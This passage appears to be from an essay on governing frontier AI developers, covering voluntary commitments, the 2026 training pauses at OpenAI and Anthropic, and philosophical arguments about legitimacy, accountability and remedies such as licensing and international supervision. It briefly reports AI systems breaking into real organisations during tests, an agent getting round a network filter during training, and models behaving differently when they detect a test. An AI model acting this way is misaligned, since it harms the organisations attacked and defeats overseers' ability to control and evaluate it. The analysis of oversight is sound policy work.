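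*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored sixteen companies on promises made to the Biden administration in 2023. On average, the companies earned little more than half of the available points. OpenAI did best, with 83 per cent. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed, and some may have done more than their score suggests, since firms have good reason not to publish details of their security.

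Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee both. President Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". A company that breaks it risks criticism from the White House, which may matter to firms that want government contracts, but a president who values speed could overlook the breach. If a company falsely advertises that it complies, the Federal Trade Commission might also treat the claim as deceptive.

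Anthropic and OpenAI promised that month to take in embedded evaluators, a promise that is already proving hard to keep. Mowshowitz credits both companies with letting evaluators in but says they have not given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Journalists can make it harder for developers to keep incidents quiet. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* made inquiries, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

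Publicity also seems to have changed Anthropic's position on legislation. After its draft bill to override some state safety laws leaked in October, critics said it would weaken SB 53, which the company had endorsed. Tech Trenches reports that within days an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise that part. By the end of November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. The company had not published a new draft by then, so critics could not compare his position with what its lobbyists were proposing.

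### The pauses of 2026

Although these penalties were weak, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's main pauses followed failures of its own systems. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it suspended for two weeks some reinforcement learning, in which models learn by earning rewards. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got round a network filter during training, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU.

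Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. He said the decision was "not due to any safety or security incidents" and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

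At the same time, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on more capable ones, and that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. However, it had released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

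Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could erase half of it. But METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace held and all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace. Progress would not stop completely, because the company could keep improving its existing models.

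Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a false claim. The blog Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside saw the original schedule, but reports that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. It accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

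That disclosure also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay by 26 October, so it did not invent the delay for the November essay. The company was then about to ask investors for a record sum and had good reason not to report a setback. The delay is therefore unlikely to have been a response to shareholders, who could not have forced one anyway.

The company's own interests explain part of it. A thief who copied the weights of its best model could erase much of its lead, so better security would benefit the company even if competitors did not pause. In the game above, this raises the value of pausing alone, perhaps enough to make outside pressure unnecessary. Security is also easier to justify to investors than a pause for the public's benefit.

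But Anthropic was under pressure when it made the decision. By October it had faced a staff resignation, the discovery that its models had broken into real organisations, and a White House demand that it report such incidents. Pausing could also give its calls for tighter rules more credibility in Washington. Amodei may sincerely believe that he acted on his own judgement, even if these pressures influenced him.

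The evidence that outside pressure influenced OpenAI is stronger, though still not conclusive. The company let a cybersecurity test continue in June despite an alert, and began its long pauses only after Hugging Face had discovered the attack and the public, regulators and Congress were asking about it. But OpenAI's leaders also learned in July how serious the problem was, and they might have paused even if nobody else had known. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is clearer evidence of influence by OpenAI's researchers, whose objections carried more weight in September than similar warnings had in June.

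A company that pauses voluntarily can restart whenever it chooses. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. If Anthropic let an outside evaluator see its original schedule, its standard for restarting and any objections from staff, the evaluator could report in January whether the company had met the standard or just become impatient.

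## Legitimacy when outsiders cannot sanction a developer

Even if Anthropic's six-week delay turns out to be exactly as long as safety requires, a critic could object that a private company had no right to make that decision for everyone else, or that no outsider could have penalized the company for deciding wrongly. People who make either objection often call the company's power illegitimate, but they would want different remedies.

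### Three separate complaints

Critics of an AI developer tend to combine three complaints: nobody authorised it, nobody can hold it accountable, and it makes bad decisions. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

A newspaper may investigate officials very well without a public mandate to do so, and it can still be sanctioned, because a court can make it pay for a libel and readers can stop buying it. Voters are in the opposite position. The constitution authorises them to choose a government, but nobody may punish them for choosing a bad one. *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026) calls this "formal unaccountability" and traces it to classical Athens. A decision can also be bad even when the people who made it had the authority to do so and faced re-election afterwards. American legislators, for example, banned alcohol by amending the Constitution in 1919,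 and the country repealed the ban in 1933.

Someone can agree with Dario Amodei's limits on military use of Claude and still object that an unelected executive set them. OpenAI's decision to let a cybersecurity test continue in June 2026 would have been a mistake even if the person deciding had been elected.

Grant and Keohane write that accountability is meant to expose and sanction both unauthorised uses of power and decisions that the accountability holder considers unwise or unjust. But sanctioning a developer for one decision does not give it the authority to make others. For example, a court can fine a developer for a reckless release without giving it the right to decide on the next one.

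### Power that nobody checks

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known argument that unchecked power is wrong in itself. In *Republicanism* (1997) he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only while the master's goodwill lasts. Pettit says a person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices and they cannot control that power. He later wrote that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

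On this view, a good safety record does not justify a developer's power over people who cannot challenge it. These people may not need a vote, since a right to sue or a regulator that must hear their complaints would give them some control.

Pettit's argument applies only to the extent that power is unchecked, and courts and governments can already check much of what developers do. The argument is strongest for decisions that outsiders rarely learn about or cannot punish, such as how a company uses an unreleased model internally. Pettit also counts harm as domination only if someone is responsible for it, which might include harm from a careless release but excludes harm from an earthquake.

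Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter have objected that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether someone could interfere. Suppose two developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling a hospital's computers this year, but a court could stop only one of them. Kramer and Carter would say that the hospital is equally free in relation to both, while Pettit would say that only the developer the court cannot stop dominates it. In practice the two views usually favour the same policies, because a developer that fears a court is likely to take more care. The views differ over a firm that would behave just as well unchecked, but outsiders can seldom identify such a firm in advance.

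Elizabeth Anderson made a related argument about employers in *Private Government* (2017). She says government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience, and it is private when the rulers can treat their decisions as none of their subjects' business. Most American employers can dismiss workers for almost any reason, including many things they say outside work. Anderson does not think the freedom to resign solves this. She compares the claim that it does to saying that Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate. In a reply in the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that firms compete for workers and so have good reason to treat them well.

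Anderson's account fits a developer's employees best, especially those whom OpenAI once asked to choose between keeping their shares and being free to criticise it. But leading AI researchers can change jobs far more easily than most workers. The account fits customers less well, because a developer can cut off their access but they can usually go to a competitor. It hardly fits bystanders, since the developer gives them no orders.

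Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies computing, has described a kind of power that doesn't depend on giving orders. Search engines and social media feeds stand between people and affect what they can find, say and do. Similarly, an AI developer's model may help decide whether a bank's customers get a loan, though they may never have opened an account with the developer. In *Power and AI* (2022), Lazar argues that such power must be justified in three respects: what it is used for, how it is used and who uses it. These roughly match the three complaints. A developer that points to the good its models do answers only the complaint that it decides badly.

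The participation model covers bystanders more directly because it gives a claim to the people a decision affects. According to Grant and Keohane's draft, the model assumes that nobody can both know and care for your interests as well as you do. A developer's staff may know far more than a Kenyan farmer about the dangers of an AI system, but they do not know better than she does how much danger she would accept for a chance of better medicine.

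### The consent reply

Many people think a private company needs no public mandate. Robert Nozick gave the classic defence of this position in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that if people rightfully own what they have and exchange it freely, the result is just, however unequal it is. On this view, a developer such as OpenAI, which sells models to willing customers under laws that forbid fraud and violence, needs no more of a mandate than a bakery does.

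The reply works well for a customer who can choose among several models or do without, but less well when refusing has bad consequences. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, note that consent is generally thought to confer legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary. They doubt that a weak democratic state joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily in this sense, because staying out would seriously damage it. A clerk whose employer requires her to use a particular model is in a similar position.

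The reply also suits ordinary businesses better than companies that claim to act for humanity. In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman objected that executives who spend their shareholders' money on social goals are in effect levying taxes and deciding how to spend them without having been elected. Anthropic's shareholders knew about its public purpose when they bought their shares, so they have little to complain about. But other people have not agreed to let Anthropic decide what benefits humanity.

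The consent reply is hardest to defend when the people affected never used the product. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's cybersecurity test, and the volunteer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked had no contract with anyone who ran the agent. Nozick would have allowed them a claim, since he thought that people who impose risks on others may owe them compensation, and that a community may forbid some activities as too dangerous.

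Some effects on bystanders don't require their consent. A translator who loses work to a chatbot suffers a real loss, but so does a shopkeeper when a better shop opens nearby, and few people think the new shop needed the shopkeeper's permission. The translator may have a claim to help from the state, but that would not give them a right to forbid the chatbot.

People exposed to a danger that has not yet harmed anyone have a stronger complaint. They did not accept the risk, so consent is a much weaker justification for training a model that might escape than for selling a well-tested chatbot. Courts seldom award damages before an injury, and after a catastrophe the developer may be unable to pay. Defenders of voluntary exchange who rely on compensation to protect bystanders therefore have a reason to support compulsory insurance or limits on the most dangerous work.

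### Expertise, majorities and the state

Other defenders of private control argue that it would produce better decisions. Developers understand their models better than voters or most officials do, and a badly informed public might ban something useful or demand something dangerous.

The philosopher David Estlund answered this kind of argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know better than others, but denies that this makes them the boss. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs and still require the patient's agreement. Pope Leo XIV made a similar point about AI in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, calling for "discrediting the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern" (quoted in Fried, *Who Governs the Machine?*). When the Vatican presented the encyclical, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that competition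 and money influence developers, so they cannot set the ethical limits of their systems alone. Expertise is a good reason to consult developers and to leave many technical choices to them, but it does not show that they should decide how much risk other people must bear.

Democratic control can also go wrong. A majority might vote to make models withhold information that a minority needs, such as advice on leaving a religion. Officials may use their control to protect themselves. Just Security mentions that Gabon's authorities suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying. Those are real problems, but they are also convenient grounds for silencing critics. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often obtain regulation that keeps out their competitors. Voters also tend to ignore foreigners, who would have no more say over an American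 agency than over an American company.

These are good reasons to protect minorities from the majority and to let courts review what officials do. They are weaker reasons for leaving the same decisions to executives, who can also favour themselves and whom voters cannot remove.

Some people fear the state more than any company because it has police, prisons and an army. A government that also controlled the most capable models could watch its citizens more closely and depend less on the cooperation of soldiers and officials. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 raised a related fear in Europe. Fried reports that a French government advisory council called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch".

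Pettit shares part of this concern. He warns that a state strong enough to prevent private parties from dominating people may dominate them itself. His solution is to divide public power and let citizens contest the state's decisions. Fear of the state is therefore a strong argument against giving one agency secret control over every model, but a weak one against letting injured people sue developers, because a lawsuit does not let ministers decide what a model does.

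### A standard for institutions that cannot be democratic

Buchanan and Keohane considered a similar problem with bodies such as the WTO and the UN Security Council. These bodies make rules for the whole world, but there is no world electorate to control them. Consent by states is not enough to make them legitimate, partly because some states oppress their own people and so have no legitimacy to confer. But if legitimacy required global democracy, every such body would be illegitimate, including useful ones.

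Legitimacy can be sociological or normative. An institution has sociological legitimacy if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and normative legitimacy if it really has that right. A chatbot's popularity could at most show sociological legitimacy. Normative legitimacy requires less than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support.

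Their proposal, which they call the Complex Standard, has several parts. Applied to a frontier developer, it gives mixed results.

| Criterion | What it asks | Result for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Do democracies that respect rights continue to consent? | The United States and the EU permit its work under their laws, but most other countries have little influence |
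| Minimal moral acceptability | Does it avoid persistent violations of basic human rights? | Probably, though a firm that kept repeating a known, deadly fault might fail |
| Comparative benefit | Does it do about as much good as any feasible alternative would? | Disputed, because people disagree about whether slower development is feasible |
| Integrity | Does its conduct match its stated procedures and goals? | Varies by firm, and critics allege several breaches |
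| Openness to challenge | Can outsiders obtain information and contest the terms on which others judge it? | Partly, but the firm often decides what they see |

Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of their criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them, though it need not meet every one. Openness has a special role because outsiders usually cannot check the other criteria without it. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer may reasonably assume that something is wrong with it. By the same reasoning, a developer that refuses outside evaluators gives the public a reason to distrust its safety claims, even if nobody has found a fault.

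Openness must also let people argue about who should judge the institution and by what standard. The World Bank answers mainly to its largest donors, so making it more accountable to them could leave the people its projects affect worse off. A developer whose evaluators report only to its investors would have the same problem.

The standard has two weaknesses when applied to companies. First, a firm can protect its integrity by lowering its promises. When Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train models without adequate safeguards, it reduced the risk of breaking its own rules without becoming any safer. Second, the test of comparative benefit depends on the alternative chosen. Each developer can claim that the world is better off with it in the lead than with a less careful rival. They could all be right, and the race could still be worse for everyone than a slower pace they all accepted.

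Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", assigning a duty to an institution merely because it can afford to carry it out and nobody else is doing so. A developer may be rich enough to retrain every worker its models displace, but this alone doesn't make retraining them its responsibility, or make its power illegitimate if it declines.

They wrote the standard for public bodies that tell others what to do, whereas a developer mostly sells a product. Keohane later adapted it to places without strong governments or real democratic publics, so it can be applied beyond its original setting. Lefkowitz's *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) likewise argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even without democracy or a fair agreement. But good results can more easily justify a rule that solves a common problem than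 a private decision to endanger strangers.

### Rating the developers' own promises

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six governance arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions, including legitimacy, accountability and non-domination. The voluntary commitments of frontier developers did worst, failing on those three dimensions and on resilience. Regulation of AI medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did best, and he rated its accountability strong because the agency can recall a device.

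Rost observes that disclosure cannot fix a system in which the developer writes the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results, because no outsider has the authority to act on what the developer discloses.

His ratings for legitimacy are less convincing. He asks whether an arrangement offers public justifications that the people subject to it could reasonably accept, but he fails the voluntary commitments mainly because they lack democratic authorisation, which is a different test. Developers publish long explanations of their safety policies. These may be poor or self-serving, but Rost would have to examine them to answer his own question. He considers the EU AI Act the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world, yet he marks it down to "strained" because he thinks its risk categories are not explained accessibly. So he judges the commitments mainly by who approved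 them and the Act mainly by how well it is explained. If legitimacy requires democratic approval, no improvement in the content of voluntary commitments could make them pass.

Rost's rating for non-domination covers only companies' promises, but domination depends on everything that checks a developer, including courts and regulators. Rost follows Pettit in asking whether affected people can effectively contest decisions, and his finding that they cannot contest a company's promises is largely true. But the families who sued Character.ai could contest what it had done, although no voluntary commitment gave them the means. The rating therefore shows only that promises by themselves leave people exposed to a developer's will.

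Rost also acknowledges that he designed the framework and made every rating himself, and he asks other researchers to repeat the exercise. He expected governance to come under more strain as AI systems become more capable relative to their overseers. But the arrangements for the most capable systems are also the newest and weakest, so he cannot tell from his six cases whether the strain comes from the capability gap or from the arrangements themselves. The FDA shows less strain than courts that use simple statistical tools in sentencing, even though it regulates more sophisticated systems, which suggests that a well-designed institution can partly compensate for the capability gap.

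### When someone else imposes the sanction

People who cannot sanction a developer themselves may have to rely on a third party to do it. Jennifer Rubenstein called this arrangement surrogate accountability in *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007). In the standard model, the people to whom an obligation is owed impose the penalty, but weak people cannot punish strong ones. Rubenstein considers surrogate accountability a second-best solution, usually inferior to the standard model, and thinks it needs different criteria because the people the surrogate acts for may have little control over what it does.

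A surrogate may act against the wishes of the people it acts for. Dovi's *Accountability as Resistance* recounts Rubenstein's example of refugees in West Africa who had sex with aid workers to obtain food. One woman told investigators that if she named the worker, his employer would dismiss him and she would be unable to feed her child. The employer may still be right to dismiss him, especially to protect others. But Rubenstein doubts that this would hold him accountable to the woman, because she rejects the standard being enforced. Lonely adults who want to keep a companion chatbot might raise a milder version of the same objection if a regulator withdrew it to protect its users.

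Surrogates can also be mistaken about what will help. Rubenstein's 2014 article *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* describes how two campaign groups, ENOUGH and Global Witness, helped write the part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 that required companies to show that their minerals did not finance conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Critics predicted that mining companies would move elsewhere and leave tens of thousands of miners jobless. Rubenstein thinks this largely happened, and cites an estimate by Congolese organisations that it seriously hurt 5 to 12 million miners and dependants. ENOUGH disputes this. The campaigners had an incentive to overstate the role of minerals in the war, and the miners had no way to dismiss them.

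She contrasts this with a 2011 report on Ghana's health insurance by Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations. The government had implied that 62 per cent of Ghanaians were covered, but the report put the figure as low as 18 per cent. Officials called the research sloppy, then changed their method and arrived at a much lower number than before. The Ghanaian partners gave Oxfam local knowledge and could tell it when it was wrong.

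*The Economist* once asked "Who elected Oxfam?", and the political theorist Laura Montanaro replies that self-appointed representatives can sometimes be democratic without elections. Rubenstein thinks the question is beside the point. Groups like Oxfam exercise power similar to that of governments, and she would judge them mainly by whether they misuse it. Her test is also more useful for judging developers' critics, who are also unelected.

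Several kinds of surrogate already act against AI developers, and each answers to someone other than the people it protects. Most American attorneys general answer to their state's voters, who may care little about a victim abroad. The European Parliament can dismiss the European Commission, but people in Africa or Asia have no vote for the Parliament. Campaign groups depend on donors. Dovi points out that the power to sanction aid agencies usually lies with funders and courts, and rarely with the people the agencies are supposed to help.

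The law could let more parties sue in a victim's place. *Torts for Nonvictims*, a law review article, proposes letting a third party bring a claim if it has better information than the victim or a stronger reason to sue. This would help after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, when the victim might prefer to stay on good terms with the developer. But a competitor might sue only to delay a rival's product, and a claimant with no injury might accept a low settlement. A court could guard against both by reviewing the claim at the start, requiring its approval for any settlement, and reserving part of the money for victims.

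The article in Just Security proposes independent oversight boards answerable "only to the public interest", but this does not give anyone the power to dismiss a board member. Meta chose many of the first members of its Oversight Board, which now recruits its own. This makes the board more independent of Meta but not accountable to anyone else. Fixed terms, published reasons for decisions, and seats for people nominated by affected groups would give outsiders some influence over the board.

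### What each remedy would supply

Proposals to make developers' power legitimate supply different amounts of authorisation and sanction.

| Remedy | Authorisation | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licensing | A legislature permits the activity in its territory | The regulator can suspend or revoke the licence |
| Citizens' assembly | A random sample of the public approves a policy | None, unless a law gives its decision force |
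| Public ownership | The government gains an owner's right to direct the firm | Ministers can dismiss managers or withhold money |
| International supervisor | States agree to it by treaty | Depends on what member states will enforce |

A licence to sell a model in Texas covers only that, and does not give the developer a mandate to decide how fast AI should change the world. Licensing would do more to reduce domination if bystanders could take part as well as the applicant. American nuclear law, for instance, lets people ask for a hearing if a reactor licence may affect their interests. An AI law could give a similar right to organisations that represent people at risk, though it would need to limit hearings to serious objections so that nobody could block a model by filing endless complaints.

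Citizens' assemblies bring ordinary people together to study a question and recommend an answer. Ireland chose 99 citizens for an assembly that in 2017 recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. In a referendum the next year, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution. Their vote authorised the change, which the assembly had made easier to propose. Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, argues that if the assembly had decided alone, everyone else would have had to defer blindly to a small group they had not chosen.

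Developers have consulted the public in weaker ways than through an assembly. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow and trained an experimental model on the results. Such exercises can reveal what people want, but if the company picks the question and may ignore the answer, the public has only advised it and has not authorised its decisions. An assembly on the pace of AI development would carry more weight if a legislature called it and promised to vote on its proposals.

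Public ownership would give at least the owning country's citizens a way to authorise and sanction a developer. The government need not own the whole firm. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share" that lets it veto some decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI developer might let a government veto its largest training runs.

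Governments are often lenient with organisations they own. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in 2016 that publicly owned American power plants and water utilities broke environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalised. A government that owned a frontier developer would also profit from the developer's speed, and people who already fear the state would fear it more. The case for ownership is strongest if an independent regulator and courts keep full power over the firm.

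Only an international supervisor could reach every country whose people bear the risk. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Rost rates its accountability as strong because inspectors can measure nuclear material, but punishment depends on the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

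Rost adds that inspectors cannot count an AI model's capabilities as they count centrifuges. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but not that it cannot, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. This is a serious problem for an agency that certifies models as safe, but less so for one that checks how many advanced chips a data centre contains.

A treaty could also leave most affected people without a real say. Dania (2021), in *Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space*, notes that only some members of the Antarctic Treaty can take part in its decisions. An AI treaty might similarly reserve decisions for the few countries with frontier developers. Even a fairer treaty would not fully replace elections. Ferejohn (2007), in *Accountability in a Global Context*, argues that legal and deliberative procedures cannot wholly replace the people's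 power to remove their rulers without giving a reason. A villager in Malawi might one day be able to complain to an international panel about an American model, but she would have no vote on who sits on the panel.
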